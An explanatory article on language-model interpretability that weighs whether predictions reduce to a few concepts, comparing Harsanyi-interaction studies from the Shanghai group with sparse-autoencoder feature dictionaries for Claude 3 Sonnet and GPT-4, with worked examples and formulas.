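# Can a large language model be explained as detecting a small number of concepts?

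## What the question asks

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One open question is whether a small number of concepts can explain the behaviour of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Shen, Cheng and colleagues asked roughly this question in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (April 2023). Their group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already reported that a few combinations of input parts, which it called concepts, reproduce the outputs of ordinary deep networks. But that evidence was experimental, without a solid proof, and came from smaller networks trained on less data. They wrote that it was "still unknown" whether the finding carried over to language models.

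They set out two opposing guesses, neither of which follows from size alone. A language model has far more parameters than a small network, so it might encode much more complex concepts. But it is also trained more carefully, which might give it clearer features and hence fewer concepts.

### Networks, tokens and scores

A deep neural network is a function with many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers (the parameters), and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. For a large language model, the examples are text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, appends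 it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this to produce an answer of any length.

In this line of work, explaining a prediction means explaining a single number, the output score. This is usually the log-odds of one particular next token. If the model gives the token probability $p$, the score is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6, while anything below 0.5 gives a negative score. The score has no upper or lower limit, which makes it convenient to split into contributions that add up. Shen and colleagues explained the token that the model rated most probable. An output score therefore concerns one next token after one text rather than a whole answer.

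To find out which words the score depends on, researchers mask some of them by replacing them with a neutral stand-in, called the baseline, and run the model again. Shen and colleagues used the padding token, a filler symbol without meaning. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model with a fixed list that stands for "no information". Since every word is either present or masked, a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ masked versions. The twelve-word green-hand text has 4,096, and a thirty-word text has over a billion.

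### How much larger language models are

The first networks in this line of work were mostly small. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers, image classifiers and networks that read rows of a table, such as census records. Some of the table networks had two or five layers of 100 neurons each, and the five-layer network had tens of thousands of parameters. The image networks were bigger. One of them, VGG-16, has well over a hundred million parameters in its standard form. For most of the networks, 10 to 100 combinations were enough to approximate the output on a given input.

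OPT-1.3B, the language model in the 2023 study, has 1.3 billion parameters. The same group has since studied models about ten times larger. Lou and colleagues compared models ranging from BERT-Large, an early language model, to Qwen2.5-14B. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) studied the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They chose only ten words or phrases per prompt as candidates for masking, which kept the number of masked versions manageable.

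The largest models of 2026 have far more parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says on the Kimi blog that its K3 model has 2.8 trillion. That is 200 times as many as Qwen2.5-14B and about 2,000 times as many as OPT-1.3B. In July 2026 the company described K3 as the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

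The gap is narrower for a single token. K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning each token passes through only part of the network. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese explainer on the model's training, puts that part at about 104 billion parameters, some seven times the size of Qwen2.5-14B. So K3 differs from the tested models much more in how much it can store than in how much it uses on any one token. Moonshot has not published how much text K3 trained on, so the same comparison can't be made for data.

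### What counts as a concept

The oldest meaning of "concept" in this research is a human label matched to something inside the network. Network Dissection (2017) compared the image regions where a unit was active with regions that people had given a label, such as "head", and assigned that label to the unit if the overlap was large enough. TCAV (2018) trained a classifier to separate a layer's activity on examples of a concept, such as stripes, from its activity on other images. It took the direction between the two groups as the concept, and tested whether moving the layer's activity in that direction raised the score for an answer such as "zebra". Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that someone has to prepare the concepts and the labelled images beforehand. Such a method can't reveal how many concepts a network has, because the researcher chose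 how many to look for.

Shen and colleagues instead define a concept as a set of input words with a joint effect on the output score, called an interaction. This effect is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in the set are present. Their example is "green hand", an expression for a novice. When both words are present, the pair raises the score for "beginner", and masking either word removes that contribution.

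Under this definition, a concept doesn't have to express a meaning or even include more than one word. When OPT-1.3B completed a sentence about Newton's laws with "line", the strongest "concept" was the single word "straight". In a sentence about the brain, one of the strongest was the set "through", "electrical" and "and", which only loosely fits the ordinary sense of "concept".

Researchers who study a model's internals use the word "concept" for a pattern in its activity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a concept as a description, in terms people can understand, of a pattern or property that the model has learned to represent. Their examples include words starting with "anti-" and the names of capital cities. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look instead for features, which are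 patterns spread over many neurons. To find them, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of features from the model's activity.

Interactions and features are different kinds of object, so we can't convert a count of one into a count of the other. The interaction between "green" and "hand" involves two positions in one text, whereas a feature for being new at something, if the model has one, would presumably also respond to "rookie" and "novice".

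### Three claims in one phrase

"A small number of concepts" can be a claim about one prediction, about the whole model, or about the computation inside it. Take the green-hand text again, with "beginner" as the next token:

1. Few concepts per prediction: of the 4,096 sets one can form from the twelve words, a few dozen account for the score of "beginner", both on the full text and on its masked versions.
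2. A small concept inventory: all the concepts the model ever uses, on this text and on texts about hepatitis, Newton or tax law, fit on a short list.
3. A computation that works by detecting concepts: some process in the network registers "green hand" as a unit, and "beginner" becomes more likely because of it.

A model can use few concepts for each prediction and still have an enormous inventory of them, just as a twelve-word sentence draws on a vocabulary of many thousands. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the best early numbers, from small networks for images, tables and 3D shapes. Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient concepts per input, counting a concept as salient if its effect was above 5% of the largest one. They then examined how long a shared list would have to be for all inputs of one category, such as motorbikes. With the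 threshold raised to 10%, lists of 30 to 100 concepts covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones.

Within a category, then, the full list of concepts is not much longer than the list for a single input. The experiment doesn't show how many concepts each further category adds, but there is reason to expect some, because Ren and colleagues had already noted that different inputs mainly trigger different sets of concepts. A language model's inputs don't fall into a short list of categories. If each of a million topics had 50 concepts of its own, every prediction would use 50 concepts, but the model would have 50 million in total.

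A prediction can also have few concepts even if the computation behind it doesn't detect concepts at all, because interactions are calculated only from output scores. If someone saved the 4,096 scores for the green-hand text in a table and computed the interactions from the table alone, they would get exactly the same interactions, even though a table doesn't detect anything.

Li and Zhang raised a version of this worry about their own group's work, that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. In response, they checked whether the same combinations recur across inputs and across separately trained networks. In most of their experiments they did, though Li and Zhang had no theoretical proof that they must. That recurrence would be hard to explain as noise. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because two networks with similar scores on the masked inputs will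 have similar interactions for that reason alone.

 

The group's later writing is more careful on this point. Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the network as a whole, not to particular neurons, and concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which introduces a method for finding influential combinations of inputs, also distinguishes which combinations matter from how the model computes with them. Looking inside the model doesn't automatically show how it computes, either. Lee and colleagues relay a warning that a classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activity may have found a correlation the network never uses.

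A model can also detect a simple concept that takes many interactions to describe. For example, a model might detect legal language and raise a score by one point whenever at least three out of ten legal terms are present. This is one concept by any ordinary standard, but describing it as interactions requires an effect for every set of three or more terms, 968 in all. A set of four terms contains four sets of three, each worth one point, so the four-term set needs an effect of −3 to bring the total back to 1. Larger sets need their own corrections for the same kind of overcounting. A long list of interactions therefore does not prove that a model lacks simple concepts.

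The two guesses from 2023 could both be right, because they concern different counts. More parameters give a model room for a larger inventory of concepts, and cleaner training might mean that fewer of them matter for a single prediction. The complexity of the concepts is separate from both counts, since a prediction could depend on a handful of interactions that each involve eight words.

Later answers fall into roughly three views. The Shanghai group holds that a few word combinations account for each prediction, in language models as in the smaller networks. The second view is that a model stores a vast number of concepts but uses only a few at a time. Feldhus and Kopf describe superposition, which would make this possible by representing each concept as a mixture of many neurons' activity. These two views can both be correct, because the first concerns word combinations and the second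 concerns internal features. The third view is that there is no fixed set of concepts to count, because the number depends on the tool and on how finely the researcher chooses to divide the model's activity.

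## The first view: a few word combinations account for each prediction

The Shanghai group, led by Quanshi Zhang, holds that a few combinations of inputs account for a network's score for one output, each raising or lowering the score by a fixed amount. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call a language model's combinations phrase patterns. In one of their examples, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to a model's score for the next token "acceleration". The score is a log-odds, so this multiplies the odds by about 1.5.

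Li and Zhang write that a network's reasoning on an input "can usually be rewritten as the detection of specific concepts". The rewriting produces a simple formula that stands in for the network, made up of a list of word combinations and their effects. For any masked version of the text, the formula adds up the effects of the combinations that are still complete. If the total is close to the network's own score on every masked version, the group regards the formula as a faithful account of how the network handles that text.

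Ren and colleagues draw the formula as a graph, with the words at the bottom, the combinations in the middle and the score at the top. They call the graph causal only in the sense that the network's input determines its output, and they make no claim about causes in the world.

### The effect of one combination

Suppose a model gives "beginner" the following scores on the green-hand text, with the other ten words masked in every case. The numbers are invented.

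| Visible words | Output score | Probability of "beginner" |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 | 5% |
| "green" | −2.8 | 6% |
| "hand" | −2.5 | 8% |
| "green" and "hand" | 1.5 | 82% |

Showing "green" alone raises the score by 0.2, and showing "hand" alone raises it by 0.5. If the two words acted independently, showing both would raise the score to −2.3. The actual score is 1.5. The difference of 3.8 is the interaction between the two words, which multiplies the odds of "beginner" by about 45.

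The general formula for the interaction of a set of words $S$ is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Here $v(T)$ is the output score when only the words in $T$ are visible, and $|S|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of words in $S$ and $T$. The sum runs over every subset of $S$, including the empty set and $S$ itself. A score gets a plus sign if an even number of the words in $S$ are missing from $T$, and a minus sign if an odd number are. For the pair, this gives 1.5 − (−2.8) − (−2.5) + (−3.0) = 3.8. For a set of three words, the sum has eight scores. The full set and the three single words get plus signs, and the three pairs and the empty set get minus signs. The signs alternate to correct for double counting, since each smaller combination is part of several larger ones.

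All four scores in the calculation for "green" and "hand" come from versions in which the rest of the sentence is masked. If the context changes the pair's effect, the change is counted as the effect of a larger set. For example, if the pair adds 4.3 instead of 3.8 when "painting" is also visible, the set "green", "hand" and "painting" has an effect of 0.5. An expression therefore produces one interaction if its effect is the same in every context, and many if its effect changes with each neighbouring word. Claiming that there are few interactions thus largely means claiming that most words in a text don't change each other's effects.

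John Harsanyi introduced the formula in game theory in 1963 to measure what a group of players earns together beyond what its smaller subgroups earn. Game theorists call this amount the Harsanyi dividend. When the formula is applied to networks, the words are the players and the output score is what they earn.

The Shapley value, a better-known quantity from the same field, gives each word a single number by dividing every interaction equally among the words in it. In the example, "green" gets 0.2 plus half of 3.8, or 2.1, and "hand" gets 2.4. The two shares add up to 4.5, the rise from −3.0 to 1.5, but they don't show that neither word raises the score much without the other. Someone who had only the shares would predict a score of −0.9 for "green" alone, when the real score is −2.8.

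### Why the effects add up to the score

Ren and colleagues proved that the full list of interactions never makes this kind of mistake. Their result, which later papers call the universal matching theorem, is that for any set of visible words $S$,

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} I(T).$$

To get the score of a masked version, add the effects of all the combinations whose words are all still visible. With nothing visible, the total is the starting value of −3.0. Making "green" visible adds 0.2, which gives −2.8. With both words visible, the total is −3.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.8 = 1.5. (Some of the group's papers treat the starting value as a separate constant instead of as the effect of the empty set. This makes no difference to the other effects.)

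The proof consists of inserting the first formula into the second and counting how often each score appears. In the example, the score for "green" appears once with a plus sign, in the effect of "green", and once with a minus sign, in the effect of the pair, so it cancels. The starting value appears twice with each sign and cancels too. Only the score for both words remains. In general, if $k$ words of $S$ are missing from some smaller set, the score of that smaller set appears with a total weight of

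$$\sum_{m=0}^{k}(-1)^m\binom{k}{m},$$

which is zero unless $k=0$, that is, unless the smaller set is $S$ itself.

The proof uses no special properties of networks, so the theorem holds for any function. It also doesn't give a shorter description, since it replaces the 4,096 scores for the twelve-word text with 4,096 effects.

Ren and colleagues measured how far several kinds of explanation were from a network's real outputs on masked inputs. For a five-layer network trained on census records, the mean squared error was 55.6 with Shapley values and less than a hundred-billionth with interactions. The theorem guarantees that interactions match the outputs exactly, so the error with interactions is just rounding. The error with Shapley values reflects how much information is lost in giving each input one number. Neither error is evidence about whether the network relies on only a few combinations.

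### From all combinations to a few

The view's empirical claim is that most effects are close to zero. If so, a short list of the largest effects should nearly reproduce the scores on all masked versions. The group usually sets the threshold at 5% of the largest effect. In the example that would be 0.19, so the effect of "green" alone, at 0.2, would just be included. At a 10% threshold it would be dropped, and every prediction for a version with "green" visible would be off by 0.2.

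An error of 0.2 is harmless, but many small errors can add up. If someone dropped 4,000 effects of 0.01 each, all with the same sign, the score for the full text would be off by 40. So even when a plot shows that most effects look tiny, one still has to check that the short list matches the scores.

Ren and colleagues used this check to shorten the list of interactions. They started with all of them and repeatedly removed whichever one reduced the match across all masked inputs the least. They chose not to recalculate the remaining effects. Doing so might have improved the match, but the new numbers would no longer be Harsanyi dividends, and they wanted to keep the meaning that game theory gives to those.

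For the table data, Ren and colleagues adjusted the baseline by starting with each variable's average and moving it a short distance towards values that produced fewer large effects. On a dataset of television news features, this left fewer strong interactions than the plain averages did. The researchers acknowledge that the number of strong interactions depends on the baseline as well as the network, and that how best to choose a baseline is an open problem.

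### Adding OR interactions

The interactions so far are AND interactions, which take effect only when all their words are visible. But if a review calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word is enough to make it negative, and the second may add little. Suppose the score for "positive" is 1 with both words masked and −1 with either or both visible. The AND formula gives −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 only corrects for counting the same drop twice, but on a list of concepts it would look as though the two words together made the review more positive.

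Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, a technical note separate from their study of small networks, added OR interactions, which take effect as soon as any of their words is visible. One OR interaction of −2 then describes the whole example. For a non-empty set $S$, the formula is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T),$$

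where $N$ is the set of all the words, so that $v(N\setminus T)$ is the score when only the words in $T$ are masked. This is the AND formula with the roles of "visible" and "masked" exchanged and the sign reversed.

OR interactions can make a description much shorter. If any one of ten interchangeable words is enough to trigger an effect, describing the effect takes 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction. The earlier example, a model that adds one point when at least three of ten legal terms are present, takes 968 AND interactions but only 56 OR interactions. This is because the point disappears only when at least eight terms are masked, and there are 56 sets of eight, nine or ten terms.

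Real networks presumably need both kinds, so the extraction procedure has to decide which part of the score each kind should explain. In the version that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on every masked version of the text and record the scores. Ten words give 1,024 scores.
2. Split each score $v(L)$ into an AND part, $\tfrac12 v(L)+\gamma_L$, and an OR part, $\tfrac12 v(L)-\gamma_L$. The adjustable number $\gamma_L$ moves some of the score from one part to the other, and each masked version has its own.
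3. Calculate the AND interactions from the AND parts and the OR interactions from the OR parts.
4. Add up the absolute sizes of all the interactions. Adjust the $\gamma_L$ to reduce this total, and repeat from step 3 until it stops falling.
5. Keep the interactions that exceed the salience threshold.

The total in step 4 penalizes large and numerous effects. For the film review, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 for the AND description and 2 for the OR description, so the procedure chooses the OR description. This choice doesn't affect the match with the model, because the two parts add up to the original score for any values of the $\gamma_L$, and the matching theorem applies to each part separately.

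The procedure also removes what the group regards as noise. The effect of a ten-word combination is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so an error of 0.01 in each score could shift the effect by as much as 10. To prevent this, the procedure can change each score slightly before splitting it if the change lowers the penalty. Li and Zhang's note limited each change to 5% of the difference between the scores for the full text and the fully masked text, while Zhang, Cheng and colleagues limit it to 1%.

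If "green" and "hand" were the whole text, that difference would be 4.5, so the 5% limit would be 0.225 and the 1% limit would be 0.045. Ignoring the separate effect of "green" would change the score of −2.8 to −3.0 and the score of 1.5 to 1.3. Each change is 0.2, which is within the 5% limit but not the 1% limit.

The same function can be split into AND and OR interactions in more than one way. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a function of five inputs, $x_1$ to $x_5$, each either 0 or 1. The function gives one point for each of these conditions that is met: $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all 1; $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1; $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1; and at least one of $x_4$ and $x_5$ is 1. Three AND interactions and one OR interaction describe the function exactly, but so do six AND interactions, because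 the point for the last condition equals $x_4+x_5-x_4x_5$. The penalty would favour the shorter list for this function.

With a real network, the result can depend on the starting values of the $\gamma_L$. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction (without their later improvements) from two different starting points on a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind from each run, and the two sets overlapped by only 21%. Starting every $\gamma_L$ at zero, as Li and Zhang's note recommends, makes the result repeatable but doesn't rule out other good results. For BERT, then, more than one small set of interactions may reproduce the scores.

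### What the experiments on smaller networks found

Ren and colleagues first tested the method on functions for which they knew the correct combinations. One was $y=x_1x_3+x_3x_4x_5+x_4x_6$, where each input is 0 or 1 and the three products are the combinations to find. They scored the method by dividing the number of combinations that appeared in both the extracted and correct lists by the number that appeared in either. On a set of such functions the method scored 1.00, while an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, scored 0.61. They then trained two kinds of five-layer network to imitate functions built from AND and OR rules. The method scored 0.97 and 0.98 on these, against 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley index.

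This is good evidence that the extraction works on a network that has learned rules of this form. It can't show that networks trained on ordinary data learn such rules, because Ren and colleagues put the rules into this network's training data.

The text networks trained on ordinary data classified sentences either by sentiment or by whether they were acceptable English. Many of the combinations were recognisable as common word pairings or parts of handwritten digits. Others helped explain mistakes. In one misclassified sentence, the words "she was" counted against acceptability, although there is nothing wrong with them.

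The group reported the same pattern of a few strong interactions and many weak ones in two further papers, *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023). Together, the papers covered text, images, tables and 3D shapes.

Li and Zhang's study of small networks, which also tested whether interactions recur, used six datasets:

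- tic-tac-toe boards
- wifi signal strengths, from which the network had to work out a location
- handwritten digits, to be sorted into threes and other digits
- faces with and without glasses
- birds and pieces of background
- 3D shapes, including motorbikes

The networks included five-layer models with 100 neurons per layer, standard image classifiers such as AlexNet, ResNet and VGG, and PointNet for the 3D shapes. Each classified at least 95% of the examples correctly.

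An image has too many pixels to mask in every combination, so Li and Zhang divided each face, bird or motorbike into about eight to ten parts and treated each part as one input. A motorbike had nine parts, including the seat, the light and the front wheel. Nine parts form 512 possible sets, and counting OR interactions about doubles the number of possible interactions. Li and Zhang typically found 20 to 80 salient interactions per input, which is between 2% and 16% of the possible total. That is a minority, but less striking than a few dozen out of the roughly one billion possible sets of words in a thirty-word text.

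The division into parts also matters for recurrence. Li and Zhang's longest shared list for a category has 100 interactions, about a fifth of the 512 possible sets. A random list of that length would cover only about a fifth of the strong interactions, compared with the 60–80% they found. Recurrence is also easier to establish for motorbikes than for text, because the front wheel is the same input in every motorbike, while the fourth word of one sentence has no particular connection to the fourth word of another. Li and Zhang report that they also found recurring interactions without marking the parts by hand.

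They also checked whether an interaction pushes the output in the same direction each time. For motorbikes, the light, front wheel and middle of the frame together raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples they show, while the handle, front wheel and front of the frame together usually lowered it. To measure this across a category, they calculated how often each interaction had its more common sign among the inputs where it was salient. The average share was usually above 0.8. A coin flip would give about 0.5, so the direction is fairly consistent but has plenty of exceptions.

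Researchers trained pairs of networks for the same task, sometimes with different architectures, and measured what share of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. The share rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 as they restricted the first network's list to stronger interactions. For randomly chosen sets, it was usually below 0.05. So the strongest interactions nearly always appeared in both networks, but up to half of those selected at the usual 5% threshold could be specific to one.

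Ren and colleagues' figures are less favourable. They compared the strengths of all the interactions in two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters, scoring identical strengths as 1. Pairs of five-layer networks scored 0.25 to 0.40. Pairs that had gone through adversarial training, which uses examples altered to mislead the network, scored 0.45 to 0.63. The two results are compatible, since Ren and colleagues' measure includes all the weak interactions and falls when strengths differ. Both suggest that the strong interactions are much more stable than the complete list.

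Li and Zhang's most informative experiments may be those in which they tried to make recurrence fail. They gave some of the wifi training examples random labels, so that the network had to memorise them one by one. In a separate test, they added random noise to the signal strengths. In both cases, a list of a given length covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the interactions had less consistent signs.

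The matching theorem necessarily held for these networks too. If the formula alone produced recurring interactions, they should have been just as common here. They were less common, which indicates that recurrence depends on whether the network has learned patterns that hold across examples.

In a third test, Li and Zhang coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, and trained image classifiers on the result. Interactions among several parts of the image were much weaker than in networks trained on the original pictures, because colour alone was enough to tell the two classes apart. A short list of interactions can therefore mean that the network has learned very little about the subject.

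### Why the group calls these patterns concepts

Ren, Gao and colleagues list three properties that interactions must have to count as a network's concepts. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are salient on a given input. The second is universal matching, meaning that the interactions reproduce the score on any masked version of the input. The third is transferability, meaning that the same salient interactions recur across inputs of the same category.

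Li and Zhang base their argument for sparsity on how people reason. In their view, symbolic thinking typically uses a small number of explicit concepts, whereas a network might be expected to use many vague features. If a network's score depended on thousands of combinations, calling each one a concept would be pointless. The transferability requirement is meant to rule out accidents, since a combination that matters for one motorbike and never again is more likely to be noise than something the network has learned about motorbikes.

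The group deliberately leaves human meaning out of these requirements. Chen and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted definition of a network's concepts, because nobody can define human concepts mathematically. Ren, Gao and colleagues set aside "cognitive issues" for a similar reason. The group's vocabulary has become more cautious. Li and Zhang cite a version of Ren, Gao and colleagues' paper with "sparse symbolic concepts" in the title, but the later version's title has "sparse interaction primitives" instead.

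The group attributes sparsity to the task rather than to a particular architecture. Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, a network that has to cope with partly hidden inputs will tend to have few salient interactions. For language models, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give a typical figure of 50 to 150 interactions per input.

Even researchers within the group have some doubt that the three properties are enough. Li and Zhang concede that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network. Chen and colleagues argue that an interaction found in only one network may reflect overfitting (learning quirks of the training data that don't hold more generally), even if the list matches the scores well. They therefore also require that networks trained for the same task share the interaction.

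Their method analyses several networks together and favours interactions the networks share, which increased the overlap considerably. A method that favours shared interactions will find more of them, so this overlap is weaker evidence that networks learn the same concepts than the overlap Li and Zhang found without selecting for it.

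## The second view: a vast inventory with few concepts active at once

The Shanghai group looks for concepts in the words of a prompt. Other researchers, most visibly at Anthropic and OpenAI, look for them in the model's internal activity and arrive at a very different total. They think a language model has millions of concepts, perhaps billions, but only a tiny fraction are active on any one token.

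The best evidence that features are concepts in something like the ordinary sense comes from individual examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had searched for features using only text. Many other features respond to the same concept in several languages. One responds both to code with a security flaw and to general discussion of such flaws. Interactions can't capture what such different inputs have in common, because each interaction is defined for particular words in one text.

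To check what the bridge feature and three others respond to, Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 passages per feature. Grades ran from 0 (irrelevant to the proposed concept) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched its concept. Passages that weakly activated it matched less closely, and for the bridge feature they included mentions of similar bridges and other monuments. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the grades don't show how many features are this clear.

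### How a network can hold more features than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer with 10,000 neurons can represent far more than 10,000 concepts, because each concept is represented by a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and the directions can overlap slightly. This works only if few concepts are active at once.

Take a layer with two neurons and three topics to represent. The numbers are invented.

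| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| law | 1 | 0 |
| cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

We test for a topic by multiplying each neuron's activity by that neuron's entry in the topic's row, then adding the results. A text about cooking scores 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the other two topics. If we ignore negative scores, only cooking remains. The two neurons therefore represent three topics, though neither neuron stands for a single topic.

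If a text is about both law and cooking, their two rows add up to an activity of 0.5 and 0.87. This activity scores 0.5 for law, 0.5 for cooking and −1 for football, so the test finds the right topics but at half their strength. If the text is about all three topics, the rows cancel and the activity is zero, the same as for a text about none of them.

Larger layers can have many more features active at once before misreadings become common. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and a million features with random directions. Any two directions are almost at right angles, with a typical overlap of about 0.01. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add a stray signal of about 0.1 to every other feature's score. With a cut-off of 0.5, we should expect to misread fewer than one of the million features. If 2,500 are active, the stray signal rises to about 0.5, and about 160,000 inactive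 features pass the cut-off.

The large inventory and the small number of active concepts depend on each other. A layer can have an enormous inventory because most concepts are irrelevant to most text, as tax law is to a sentence about hepatitis.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks in 2022, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Templeton and colleagues find the hypothesis useful but say it "isn't that tested". They also think it quite plausible that some features need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

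### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's activity is a sum of a few overlapping directions, it should be possible to work backwards from many examples to the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. The learned list of directions is its dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the procedure is:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text. For each token, record the activity $x$ at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers.
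2. Encode. For each candidate feature $i$, compute a strength $f_i=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are adjustable. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is inactive unless its weighted sum is positive. There are many more candidates than numbers in $x$.
3. Decode. Multiply each strength by that feature's direction $d_i$, and add the results to a constant: $\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i d_i$.
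4. Calculate the loss, $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is the sparsity rule, a charge for every active feature in proportion to its strength.
5. Adjust the weights, constants and directions slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with more tokens.

The penalty includes the length of each direction, $\lVert d_i\rVert$, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without changing the rebuilt activity.

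In the two-neuron example, strengths of 0, 1 and 0 for law, cooking and football exactly reproduce the activity for a cooking text. So do strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The sparsity rule makes training favour the first description because its strengths total 1, while those of the second total 2.5.

The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss for the cooking text is lowest when the strength is 0.9 rather than 1, because lowering the strength slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided shrinkage with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the error. With the same number of active features, TopK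 rebuilt the activity more accurately than the ordinary penalty, and the advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

Unlike TCAV, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a researcher to supply a list of concepts. People or other language models name the features afterwards by reading the passages where each feature is most active.

But researchers choose the size of the dictionary and either $\lambda$ or $k$. Under TopK, the same number of features is active on "the" as on a rare technical term, which Gao's group considers "likely suboptimal". The number of active features therefore reflects the researchers' choices at least as much as it reflects the model. Those choices don't guarantee that so few features will reconstruct the activity well, or that people will be able to interpret them.

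### The two large dictionaries of 2024

Until 2024, most research on sparse autoencoders used small models, such as the one-layer language model in an earlier Anthropic study. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many of the features were dead, which they defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

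| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest, that is at most one in 40,000 of the live features. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so the description missed up to 35%.

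The dictionaries also lacked concepts that the model had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then examined which concepts get a feature, using 100 to 200 examples from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended on how often its name occurred in a sample of text like the training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the name's frequency was above roughly one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

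If the pattern continues, a dictionary will need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton's group had no estimate of how many features the model has, but thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. Finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take more computing power than training the model did.

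Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead, mainly because the researchers started each feature with matching encoder and decoder directions and added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The dictionary therefore had about 15 million live features, more than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was twice the size. The researchers chose the number of features active on each token, $k$, and set it at 32 when comparing models in the GPT-4 family.

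The researchers also measured how well GPT-4 predicts text when the rebuilt activity replaces the real activity. Its accuracy dropped to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. This is a substantial loss for a change at one layer, though it doesn't mean GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, because models improve slowly as training grows.

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from using the rebuilt activity with the damage from setting the layer to zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading, because setting the layer to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

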